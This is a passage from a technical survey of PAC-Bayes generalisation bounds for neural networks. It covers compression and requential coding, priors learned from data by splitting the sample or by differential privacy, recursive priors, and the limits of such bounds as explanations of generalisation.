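
Compute-optimal training, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, uses about 20 tokens per weight. If the message uses 4 bits per weight, C is 4 × 0.693/20, or 0.139 nats per token, for a model of any size. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the two terms without τ then add up to 2.0 nats. This sum doesn't shrink as models grow, but the bound can still improve because the training loss falls, the loss varies less, and rounding does less harm to larger models.

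Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, reduced C itself by going back to a shared initialisation. Their message describes a training run instead of a set of weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained "student" model. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of possible training batches, using a random seed that both sides know. The sender also has a "teacher" model, which trains on real data. The sender uses the teacher's probabilities to select a batch that is distributed like the teacher's own output, then transmits its number. Both sides train the student on that batch and move to the next step.

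The number of the chosen batch takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits to send on average. If the two models agree, the sender can choose the first batch, and the message is almost empty even though the text in the batch is unpredictable. Prequential coding, the older method, has to transmit the training data itself, so its message keeps growing after the model has stopped learning. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the new method needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token.

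For compute-optimal language models, the message is close to 1 bit per weight. At exactly 1 bit, C would be 0.035, and the 2.0 nats above would fall to 0.64. For models of up to a billion weights, the number of bits per weight falls as the models grow, so the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks too. The bounds are tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. For models that predict single characters, the bound on the gap was 0.26 nats per character at 247 million weights.

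At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter descriptions, whereas Lotfi and colleagues found the opposite for image networks in 2022. The method also detects memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the description grew faster. The best bound came after about one pass.

Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M was 39 bits per weight. The models and the amount of training differ, which limits the comparison, but the priors also differ. Scherlis and Belrose used the initial distribution as their prior, whereas Qiu and colleagues' prior is roughly the distribution of networks produced by starting at w₀ and training on randomly chosen messages. This prior already incorporates the learning algorithm, so a network can be far from w₀ in every weight and still have a short description.

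Nobody has sent such a message. The time needed to find the right batch grows exponentially with the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues compute the expected length by adding up divergences during training. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimate that random variation in the message length is below 1% with 99% probability. The bound holds as long as the code exists, even if using it would be slow.

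Researchers have also begun to study later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning on answers a program can check (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

### The compressed network and the original

All these bounds apply to the network that the receiver reconstructs. Their relevance to the network people would actually use depends on how similar the two networks are. In Lotfi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the two were very different. The compressed GPT-2 had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits, which is useless. Lotfi and colleagues had trained the compressed model separately within the subspace instead of compressing the ordinary one.

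Rounding a finished model to a few bits per weight keeps it much closer to the original. Qiu and colleagues' student model also follows its teacher closely, but their bound applies only to the student.

Extending a compressed network's bound to the original network requires a limit on the difference between them. For error rates, the original's true error is at most the compressed network's true error plus the probability that the two disagree on a new example. If the compressed network has a bound of 11% and they disagree on 2% of new pictures, the original's true error is at most 13%. Estimating the disagreement requires new pictures but no labels. Bazinet and colleagues also obtain their bounds through surrogate models. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) does something similar for losses. It adds to its bound the measured difference in loss between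 a language model and its simpler substitute, along with a Hoeffding term for sampling error.

The difference between the original and compressed networks must be measured on examples new to both. The two may agree almost perfectly on the training set because both have fitted it, yet often disagree on new data. But if new labelled examples are available, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound for the original network without the compressed one.

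## The view that the prior should be learned from data

Random initial weights contain no information about the task. If the prior is centred on them, the KL divergence reflects everything the network learns, including what it would have learned from any other sample of the same kind. For the fully connected MNIST network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the divergence was 0.138 nats per training example. Even with no training errors, a divergence that large guarantees only that the true error is at most 13%.

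In *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020), Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues call choosing a data-free prior "a wild guess" about what the posterior will look like. The alternative is to learn the prior from data in a way that keeps the bound valid.

### Splitting the sample

A prior fitted to the same examples used to compute the bound can reduce the divergence to zero, even for a network that has merely memorised random labels. The simplest remedy is to split the sample S into two parts, S₁ and S₂, build the prior P from S₁, and apply the theorem to S₂. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed this in 2007, according to the short history in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed it further in 2012.

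Once S₁ is known, P is fixed, and the examples in S₂ are still independent draws from their source. The theorem therefore holds with the size of S₂ as its number of examples, provided the training error in the bound is also computed on S₂ alone. The posterior can be trained on both parts, because the theorem holds for every Q at once, however Q was chosen. If k of the m examples are used to learn the prior, all m can be used to train the posterior, and the other m − k are used to evaluate the bound.

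Training the prior on part of the data leaves fewer examples for the bound, so each remaining nat of divergence loosens it more. Suppose there are 60,000 examples and a prior centred on the initial weights gives a divergence of 5,000 nats, or 0.083 per example. If training the prior on half of the examples lowers the divergence to 50 nats, the penalty falls to 0.0017 nats per example, even though only 30,000 examples are left for the bound. The table gives the limit on the true error for a stochastic network that gets 2% of the remaining examples wrong, using Maurer's version of the theorem with δ = 0.05. The last two rows assume a perfect prior, with a divergence of zero.

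| Examples for the prior | Examples for the bound | KL (nats) | KL per example | Limit on the true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 5,000 | 0.083 | 13.4% |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 50 | 0.0017 | 3.0% |
| 54,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 2.8% |
| 59,400 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 4.9% |

If half the examples go to the prior, each nat of divergence counts twice as much as before, so the penalty shrinks only if the divergence falls by more than half. If 90% go to the prior, the divergence has to fall by more than 90%. As the last row shows, even a perfect prior is useless if too few examples remain to measure the error. Ambroladze and colleagues noticed that giving up part of the sample does not always help.

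### The best prior for a known source of data

Under the theorem, the prior may depend on the distribution the sample is drawn from, but not on the sample itself. If we knew that distribution, which prior should we choose?

John Langford and Avrim Blum answered this in 2003. Fix a learning method, which turns each sample S into a posterior Q(S), and let P* be the average of these posteriors over all the samples that one might have drawn. For any other prior P,

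average of KL(Q(S)‖P) = average of KL(Q(S)‖P*) + KL(P*‖P).

This follows from splitting log(Q/P) into log(Q/P*) + log(P*/P). Drawing a sample and then a network from Q(S) is the same as drawing a network from P*, so the second term averages to KL(P*‖P). This is never negative, so P* gives the smallest average divergence. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) call P* the oracle prior in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, because computing it requires knowing the data distribution.

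A network with a single weight shows how much a learned prior can reduce the divergence. The weight starts at 0, and training moves it to 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, depending on the sample. The prior P and the posterior Q are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Q is centred on the trained weight. If P is centred on the initial value, the average divergence is (0.81 + 1.21)/2 divided by 0.02, or 50.5 nats. If P is centred on 1.0, the average trained value, the divergence is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5 nats. The difference of 50 nats comes from the average shift from 0 to 1.0, which does not depend on the sample.

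With the oracle prior, the average divergence is the mutual information between the sample and the trained network, which measures how much the network depends on the particular sample drawn. For Gaussians with a fixed variance σ², the best centre for the prior is the average of the trained weights over samples, and the average divergence is the total variance of the trained weights divided by 2σ².

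Some theorists have bounded the divergence without computing the prior. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor compared a Gibbs posterior, with density proportional to exp(−τ ê(h)), to a prior with density proportional to exp(−τ e(h)), where ê is the training error and e is the true error. They proved a bound whose right-hand side depends only on τ, δ and the number of examples m. When τ is large, the main term is τ²/(2m²), which reaches half a nat per example when τ equals m.

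The bound does not depend on the data distribution, which the prior was supposed to exploit, so it must also hold for random labels. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) examined the effect of this on MNIST in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*. With random labels, the network began to overfit heavily once τ exceeded the number of training examples, and the bound rose too. With the true labels, the bound rose in the same way, but the network kept generalising well.

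### When some examples matter more than others

Dziugaite and colleagues showed that data splitting, which builds the prior from part of the sample, can give a tighter bound than the oracle prior, even though the oracle prior is chosen with exact knowledge of the distribution.

Their argument uses a linear form of the bound. For a constant β between 0 and 1, fixed in advance,

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q)/β + ( KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) ) / (2β(1 − β)m).

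Now let the prior be the average posterior over all samples that begin with the same k examples as ours, and leave those k examples out of the bound. Write I for the mutual information between the trained network w and the sample S, and I′ for what is left of it once we know the first k examples. The new prior gives a better bound on average if

I/m − I′/(m − k) > 2(1 − β)B + k log(1/δ) / (m(m − k)).

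Here B is the amount by which the expected error on the remaining examples exceeds that on the whole sample. B is zero if one picks the k examples at random. The last term is small unless k is close to m.

By the chain rule, I − I′ is the information that the first k examples carry about the trained network. The left-hand side is therefore positive exactly when those examples carry more information per example than the sample as a whole. If all examples have equal influence and the information adds up evenly, learning the prior from the first k examples brings no gain.

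The toy example in Dziugaite and colleagues' paper has 100 training examples, each with a useful signal in a few dimensions and noise in 1,000 others. A linear classifier is trained in one pass over them, with a step size of 1/t for the t-th example. Noise from that example is therefore scaled by 1/t in the final weights, and the variance it contributes is proportional to 1/t². The first example accounts for 61% of the sample noise in the final weights, and the first 24 together account for 98%. With the oracle prior, the expected bound is at least 1.1, which is vacuous. With a prior based on the first 24 examples, it is at most about 0.15, although only 76 examples remain to compute it.

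The example depends on the shrinking step size, which is common in practice, but we would need an experiment to learn how real networks behave.

### Predicting where SGD will end up

Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network by SGD on the full sample, then a second on only the first k examples, both from the same initial weights w₀. The two runs used the same batches in the same order, so they were identical until the second had gone through its k examples once. The posterior was a Gaussian around the first network's final weights. The prior was a Gaussian around the second network's weights at the step, chosen from a short list, where they were closest to those final weights. A union bound over the list added a negligible amount to the generalisation bound.

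Two runs of SGD can normally end far apart, even on the same data, but in these paired runs the final weights were correlated, and the correlation grew with k. Dziugaite and colleagues infer that most of the variability in SGD comes from the beginning of training. The prior still depends on the initial weights, because both runs start from them. If k is zero, the prior is centred on w₀, as in Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 method.

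For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the best bound was about 11%, compared with Zhou and colleagues' 46% and the 11.6% that Lotfi and colleagues later reached by compression. The bound became looser when SGD continued to a lower training error. The last stages of training seem to move the weights in ways that a run on fewer examples does not predict.

They also approximated the oracle prior by training on a "ghost sample", a second set of examples used for nothing else. This brought the prior closer to the posterior when k was small. Once k reached 40% of the sample, the ghost sample made no visible difference, so the ordinary split already provided most of the benefit of knowing the distribution.

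In a further experiment they took the prior from the first k examples and then minimised the bound directly, as Dziugaite and Roy had done in 2017, instead of trying to bound the error of SGD's own solution. The bound and the test error both fell steeply until k reached about 90% of the sample. This agrees with the table of assumed numbers above, where the bound is best with 6,000 of 60,000 examples left after choosing the prior. For ResNet-20, an image network with about 270,000 weights, the stochastic network had a test error of around 20% on CIFAR-10 and a bound of around 23%. Ordinary training gave a test error of about 16%.

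In the same experiments, Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce the 2.3% bound that Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari reported in 2019 for ten-class MNIST with an untrained prior, even after corresponding with them. With the same network design and a prior centred on the initial weights w₀, their average bound over ten seeds was 30.3%, with a test error of 11.6%. When they used 70% of the data to learn the prior, the bound fell to 3.1% and the test error to 2.2%.

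They also checked whether better prior variances would help, by calculating the bound with each weight's variance set to the value that best suited the posterior. The theorem does not allow this choice, but the calculation shows how much there is to gain. The bound fell substantially for a prior centred on w₀, but hardly at all for a prior learned from a large share of the data, because its well-placed centre had already removed most of the penalty.

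### Trained and untrained priors side by side

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, running trained and untrained priors through the same procedure. They left the untrained prior at its random initial weights and trained the other, also from random weights, by minimising the training loss on half of the data. The trained prior easily overfitted, so they used dropout, which switches off random units during training, but only while training the prior. They then started the posterior at the prior and trained it to minimise the bound.

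These are the MNIST results for the training objective that gave the best bounds overall. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 600 units, and the convolutional network has four layers.

| Network | Prior | Test error at the prior's centre | KL per example | Test error of the stochastic network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | untrained | 87.9% | 0.1383 | 9.2% | 31.6% |
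| Fully connected | trained | 2.0% | 0.0010 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Convolutional | untrained | 94.8% | 0.1039 | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Convolutional | trained | 1.0% | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The divergence per example fell more than a hundredfold, and the bounds came within one percentage point of the test errors. Accuracy was also close to that of ordinary training, which gave test errors of 1.5% and 0.9%.

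In both cases, though, the stochastic network was no more accurate than the prior it started from. All the useful learning on MNIST happened in the first stage, and the second stage did little more than certify the result.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then trained three larger convolutional networks, with about 6, 10 and 13 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They used only trained priors for these networks. The table gives the results for the square-root objective, which produced the tightest bounds on this dataset.

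| Layers | Data for the prior | Test error at the prior's centre | Test error of the stochastic network | Bound | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 25.2% | 25.4% | 29.0% | 19.5% |
| 9 | 70% | 21.7% | 21.6% | 23.8% | 19.5% |
| 13 | 50% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 21.3% | 15.7% |
| 13 | 70% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| 15 | 50% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 19.5% | 14.1% |
| 15 | 70% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 14.1% |

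Using another 20% of the data to learn the prior improved both the accuracy and the bound in every case. The deepest network had the best bounds, despite having the most weights. Another objective, which penalised the divergence relatively less, let the posterior improve on the prior. With half of the data used to learn the prior, this objective lowered the 9-layer network's test error from 25.2% to 23.1%, but the bound rose to 37.3%.

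García-Pérez and colleagues left trained priors out of their experiments because they consider the method, on tasks as hard as CIFAR-10, equivalent to a train-test split.

### Choosing among many priors

Training a prior produces a different set of weights after each pass through the data (an "epoch"), and the last set is not always the best. Practitioners usually choose an epoch by its error on a validation set, and Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) choose a prior the same way. They train a network on S₁ for T epochs and centre one Gaussian on the weights from each epoch. Then they pick the prior with the lowest error on S₂ and train the posterior starting from that prior.

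S₂ can be used both to choose the prior and to compute the bound, because all T priors are fixed before anyone looks at S₂. A union bound makes the theorem hold for all of them at once, so it holds for whichever one is chosen. The correction is log T, which for 100 epochs is 4.6 nats, or 0.00015 nats per example over 30,000 examples.

Their bound also covers a single network drawn once from the posterior, where the usual theorem needs a stochastic network. For Gaussians with equal variances, the guarantee reads

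kl( ê(h) ‖ e(h) ) ≤ ( ‖w − v‖²/σ² + log(16T√m/δ³) ) / m,

where v is the centre of the chosen prior, w the centre of the posterior, and m the size of S₂. The distance term is twice as large as in the usual Gaussian formula. With an untrained prior, doubling a penalty of several thousand nats would be a serious loss. With a trained one it hardly matters, so good priors also make it easier to give guarantees for ordinary networks.

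### Private priors from the whole sample

A split leaves fewer examples for the bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) found a way to use the whole sample for both the prior and the bound, provided that no single example has much influence on the prior. They express this through differential privacy, a concept that computer scientists developed to protect personal data. A random procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set B of possible outputs,

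probability of B given S ≤ exp(ε) · probability of B given S′.

If such a procedure chooses the prior P(S), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( ê(Q) ‖ e(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P(S)) + log(4√m/δ) ) / m + ε²/2 + ε√( log(4/δ)/(2m) ).

The two terms with ε are the correction for using the data twice. They come from a result of Cynthia Dwork and colleagues about adaptive data analysis. Consider the event that the bound fails. If the prior were independent of the sample, the probability of this event would be at most some δ′. For an ε-private prior, the probability is at most exp(c)·δ′ + δ/2, where

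c = ε²m/2 + ε√( m log(4/δ)/2 ).

Setting δ′ to exp(−c)·δ/2 brings the total back to δ. The theorem contains log(1/δ′), so the right-hand side grows by c/m, which gives the two extra terms.

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.0001 nats per example for ε = 0.01, 0.0056 for ε = 0.1, and 0.51 for ε = 1. At ε = 1, the bound on the true error would be about 40% even if the divergence and the training error were both zero. At ε = 0.1, the correction is equivalent to adding about 340 nats to the divergence, which is well worthwhile if the alternative is a divergence of several thousand.

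A differentially private prior with ε = 0.1 can't fit the data closely. One private procedure is to draw the prior's centre from a Gibbs distribution with parameter τ. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, this procedure has ε = 2τ/m, where m is the number of training examples. For 60,000 examples and ε = 0.1, τ can be at most 3,000, but it has to be much larger for a network to fit its training set well.

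Nobody knows how to draw exactly from such a distribution over a network's weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) therefore used a noisy version of SGD that approaches it over time. They proved that a prior centre close enough to a private one also gives a valid bound, once the bound is further corrected for the distance between them. They could not measure how close their networks had come, so the figures below assume they were close enough. On MNIST, they drew the prior with τ = 1,000, then trained the posterior with higher values of τ.

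| τ for the posterior | Test error | Bound with the private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | vacuous |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | vacuous |

The bound with a private prior is nonvacuous where the earlier formula fails, because its divergence term still depends on the actual data. However, it is much looser than bounds from a plain split of the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the same network design and obtained a bound of 2.8% with a test error of 2.0%.

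### Where the proof needs a data-free prior

Privacy is a strong condition, and Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) asked exactly which step of the proof requires something like it. They found that the change of measure works for any prior, including one fitted to the whole sample. For any function f of the sample and the network, and any fixed rule that turns samples into posteriors, with probability at least 1 − δ,

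(average of f over Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P(S)) + log(ξ/δ),

where ξ is the average of exp(f) over random samples S and networks drawn from P(S). The usual way to limit ξ, exchanging the two averages, is not available for a data-dependent prior, so one needs another.

In the earlier example of a prior trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, the prior depends on the sample. The divergence is zero, so this dependence appears in ξ instead. With f = m · kl(ê‖e), each sample contributes about exp(m log 10) to ξ. For 50,000 examples, log ξ is about 115,000 nats, or 2.3 per example. The resulting upper bound on the true error is 90%, so the inequality still holds.

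To get a useful bound, one has to show that ξ is small without knowing the data distribution. Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) did this for a Gibbs prior fitted to the full sample, with density proportional to exp(−γ ê(h)) relative to some base distribution. Changing one example alters this prior only slightly if γ is small compared with m. They proved that the generalisation gap is at most

( KL(Q‖P(S)) + 2(1 + 2γ/√m) + log((1 + √e)/δ) ) / √m,

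where the e in the last logarithm is the number 2.718. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence vanishes. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and γ = 1,000, the gap is then at most 9.1 percentage points. With γ = 10,000 it is at most 69 points. The divergence is divided by √m instead of m, so a difference of just 50 nats between posterior and prior would add 20 points.

They also showed that the correction for privacy works for a whole family of PAC-Bayes bounds, not only the one that Dziugaite and Roy had used, and they proved a result for linear regression with squared errors, a loss with no upper limit. So far, this work is useful mainly because it shows what one has to prove for a new kind of prior. It does not yet offer a better bound for a deep network than splitting the data does.

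### Updating the prior in stages

In Bayesian statistics, a posterior can serve as the prior for the next batch of data without losing information. PAC-Bayes bounds with a data split lack this property, because the sample size in the bound includes only the examples not used to build the prior, however many were used to build it. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares this to a leaky pipeline, since confidence in the old prior is lost whenever a new posterior replaces it.

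A partial repair came from Mhammedi and colleagues in 2019. Besides the prior, they trained a single reference classifier h* on S₁ and split the true error in two:

e(Q) = ( e(Q) − e(h*) ) + e(h*).

The second part involves one fixed classifier, so it needs no KL divergence. The first part, the excess error, is often easier to bound than the error itself. If Q and h* make mostly the same mistakes, the difference between their losses is zero on most examples and has small variance. Both parts still use only S₂.

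Wu and colleagues replaced the reference classifier with the prior itself, scaled by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

e(Q) = ( e(Q) − γ e(P) ) + γ e(P).

The last term is again the true error of a stochastic network, and P is itself a posterior relative to some earlier prior P₀ that used no data. A posterior may depend on any part of the sample, so a bound on e(P) can use all of S, including S₁, the part that trained P. Only the bound on the excess error has to rely on S₂. One can then split S₁ in the same way and repeat the step any number of times, with a union bound over the stages that loosens the result slightly.

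The excess error takes four values on each example (−γ, 0, 1 − γ and 1), and the ordinary kl form of the theorem cannot use its low variance. Wu and colleagues therefore write the excess error as a weighted sum of quantities that are each 0 or 1, and apply the theorem to each separately.

They tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with γ = ½ and up to eight stages. The stages grew from 469 examples in the first to 30,000 in the last, so that the early stages could find a reasonable region using few examples and leave most of the data for later stages.

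| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior without data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half of the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| The same, with excess error | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
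| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

With two stages the bound was worse than that of Mhammedi and colleagues' method, but with eight it was clearly better. The final bound on MNIST, after eight stages, was 15.8%. Apart from rounding, this is the sum of 8.3%, which is half the seventh-stage bound of 16.6%, and the 7.4% bound on the excess error. The divergence per example fell from 0.031 nats at the second stage to 0.0006 at the last, because each new posterior stayed close to a prior that was already good.

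These results are strong only relative to the baselines in the same table. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a bound of 2.8% on MNIST from one even split, using a prior with a test error of 2.0%. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the stochastic network that started from a prior trained on half of the data misclassified 37% of the test images. The recursive method clearly uses the sample more efficiently within their set-up, but this doesn't show that it would improve on a split with a well-trained prior. It has little room to do so on MNIST, where the bound from such a split is already within a percentage point of the test error.

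## Whether a PAC-Bayes bound explains generalisation or only certifies it

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used a prior trained on half of the data to guarantee an error of at most 2.8% on MNIST. Such a guarantee requires only a valid theorem and small values for the terms in the bound. To explain the low error, a bound would also have to identify a property of the network, the training or the data without which the error would be higher.

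Zhang and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement for explanations of generalisation in a 2021 follow-up to their random-label paper. A quantity that is the same for real and random labels cannot explain generalisation, because only the network trained on real labels generalises. Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes bounds clearly meet this requirement, and Dziugaite and Roy's results support this (their bound on the error was 16.1% for true labels and vacuous for random ones). But the error on a held-out test set also meets the requirement without explaining why the network generalises, so meeting it is not enough to make a bound an explanation.

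### What the best possible bound depends on

Picard-Weibel and colleagues asked how low a bound can go for a given prior if one is free to choose any posterior. For Catoni's bound, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior. Substituting it into the bound gives

lowest bound = −(1/λ) · log( average of exp(−λ ê(h)) over P ) + λ/(8m) + log(1/δ)/λ.

The bound depends on the network h only through its training error ê(h), so knowing what share of the prior's mass lies at each level of training error is enough to calculate it.

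The same is true of most other PAC-Bayes bounds. If we redistribute the mass of any posterior Q among networks with equal training error in proportion to P, the average training error stays the same and the divergence from P cannot rise, so the bound gets no worse. The best Q therefore reweights P using only each network's training error ê(h), and its divergence from P is effectively between two distributions over that single number, however many weights the network has. The exceptions include bounds that use the variance of the losses, such as the one by Mhammedi and colleagues.

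This helps explain why the divergence did not grow with network size in the CIFAR-10 results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Their priors were already trained, and larger networks had lower errors at that stage, so there was less to gain by moving probability mass towards better networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues stress that the bound does not explain why the larger networks had lower errors.

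If labels are drawn uniformly at random from ten classes, any fixed classifier gets all m training labels right with probability 10^(−m). Averaged over these random labellings, the mass that any fixed prior puts on perfect fits is therefore also 10^(−m). If a prior chosen without using the data puts far more mass than this on networks that fit the true labels, it must suit the data in some way. The bound measures how well the prior suits the data but not why, so an explanation of generalisation would have to add the reason.

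### How much prior mass a guarantee needs

Suppose that we want Catoni's bound to guarantee an error of at most G. Rearranging the formula above gives

average of exp(−λ ê(h)) over P ≥ exp( −λG + λ²/(8m) ) / δ.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4mG, where it equals exp(−2mG²)/δ. For G = 1.5%, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, that is 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Networks with high training error contribute almost nothing to the average, so the prior needs roughly this much mass on networks with low training error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, that for every λ the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its mass on networks with a training error below 1.65%, although their formula gives a limit nearer 1.67%. They also calculate numerically a stricter requirement of 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ on networks with an error below 1%.

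The paper compares the proved requirement with two very generous hypothetical priors for MNIST. The first separates the ten digits perfectly but assigns the ten names to the ten groups at random. Only one of the 10! possible assignments is right, which gives a mass of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, well above the requirement. The second sorts the pictures into 20 equal clusters, each containing only one digit, and labels each cluster at random. One wrong label means an error of 5%, so all 20 must be right. The probability of this is 10⁻²⁰, far below the requirement despite the perfect sorting. (The paper gives 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰, from a formula for an upper limit.)

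However, these figures depend heavily on the choice of Catoni's bound, which is loose when the training error is close to zero. In Maurer's version of the kl form, a perfect fit can have a divergence of up to

60,000 · log(1/0.985) − log(2√60,000/0.035) ≈ 897 nats

and still have a guaranteed error of 1.5%. A prior mass of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on perfect fits is then enough. Random labels for 389 pure clusters would meet this condition, whereas Catoni's bound allows only ten. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less mass. The dependence on training error alone survives the change of bound, but the claim that an uninformed prior could hardly meet the requirement is much weaker.

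### Split-data bounds beside a plain test

Priors trained on part of the data easily meet these requirements, but a simpler method is to use the examples held back from the prior as an ordinary test set for the network at its centre. Picard-Weibel and colleagues took the test errors that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had published for such networks, in this paper and a related one, and calculated the guarantee each error would give if it had been measured on the held-back examples. These are six of their fourteen cases.

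| Data and network | Test error at the prior's centre | PAC-Bayes bound | Test bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam detection) | 7.7% | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity (price movements) | 22.1% | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, half of the data for the prior | 25.2% | 29.0% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of the data for the prior | 14.9% | 16.7% | 15.6% |

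The test bound was tighter in every case except Electricity. It also covers an ordinary network, while the PAC-Bayes bound covers a stochastic one. The PAC-Bayes method would have an advantage if the posterior improved much on the prior, but a tight bound usually needs a small variance and a small divergence, which keep the posterior almost identical to the prior.

### The four kinds of prior as explanations

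A PAC-Bayes bound explains generalisation least when its prior is learned from data. A low bound confirms that the network at the prior's centre generalises, but the reason it does so lies in the first stage of training, which the bound does not cover.

When the prior is centred on the initial weights, a low bound means that a noise-tolerant region of low error lies close to the starting point. For random labels there is no such region. The bound does not explain this difference. García-Pérez and colleagues found that the bound varied little between random initialisations, so the particular values of w₀ are unlikely to be the reason.

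The prior over functions comes closest to an explanation. Its bias towards simple functions is a property of the network that researchers can measure before seeing any data. When Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened this bias, generalisation on simple targets got worse. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* states that the bound is small when the learner's bias aligns with the data. The explanation therefore also requires that real labels follow fairly simple functions.

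Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that deep networks have a suitable natural prior. In very wide networks with standard random weights, the outputs become insensitive to the input as the number of layers goes to infinity, and the bound becomes loose or vacuous. This concern is fair for extremely deep networks, but Valle-Pérez and colleagues obtained estimated bounds of 13% to 19% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with networks of ordinary depth.

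A prior based on short descriptions needs the same premise about the data, but it uses a code that somebody designed instead of the network's own bias. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues benefit from a real insight into generalisation, but they credit that insight to the idea of compression, not to PAC-Bayes theory.

### Problems on which the bounds must fail

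Roi Livni and Shay Moran found in 2020 that PAC-Bayes bounds can fail on a problem that is easy to learn. In their example, the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to n, and a threshold classifier labels x as 1 if x is greater than some k and as 0 otherwise. Any threshold that fits the sample generalises well, and the number of examples needed does not depend on n. The VC dimension is 1, so classical VC theory gives a useful bound.

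*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) restates their theorem. For every learning rule, there is a data distribution whose labels exactly follow some threshold, such that for any prior, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence is greater than N or the true error is greater than 1/4. N can be as large as one likes if n is large enough. The distribution is chosen before the prior, so even the oracle prior fails.

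The theorem matters in practice only when n is enormous. A uniform prior over all n thresholds gives a divergence of at most log n, which is 22 nats for 32-bit numbers. With 60,000 examples and a perfect fit, n would have to be around 10^(18,000) before this prior's error bound reached 50%. In 2021, Peter Grünwald, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou showed how to avoid the problem by letting the prior depend on 2m examples, a random half of which form the training set. Thresholds can divide 2m numbers in at most 2m + 1 ways, so a uniform prior over these divisions has a penalty of at most log(2m + 1), or 11.7 nats for 60,000 training examples.

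*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) gives a related result for gradient descent on convex problems, where other methods of proof already give good guarantees. It constructs cases in which the PAC-Bayes penalty cannot fall below a certain limit, again using the average posterior as the prior. The cases are artificial, but they rule out a general PAC-Bayes account of why gradient descent generalises.

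Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter's *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) concerns a different kind of bound, uniform convergence, which limits the largest difference between training error and true error over a whole class of classifiers. In their example, each input has a signal part, which reveals the label, and a noise part with very many dimensions. A linear classifier's weights start at zero, and one step of gradient descent sets them to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

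With suitable scaling, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct label, and a training example's own noise adds about 32. The noise from all the other examples nearly cancels. So the score is about 36 on a training example and about 4 on a new one, and the classifier gets both right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the same classifier gets every altered example wrong.

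The altered sample is just as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. Even a class restricted to classifiers that the algorithm produces from typical samples therefore contains a nearly perfect classifier that gets a typical sample entirely wrong. Any uniform bound must then allow for a difference of nearly 100 percentage points between training and test error. Nagarajan and Kolter observed similar behaviour in a wide network trained to separate points on two concentric spheres, and they extended the argument to PAC-Bayes bounds that have been converted to apply to a network without noise.

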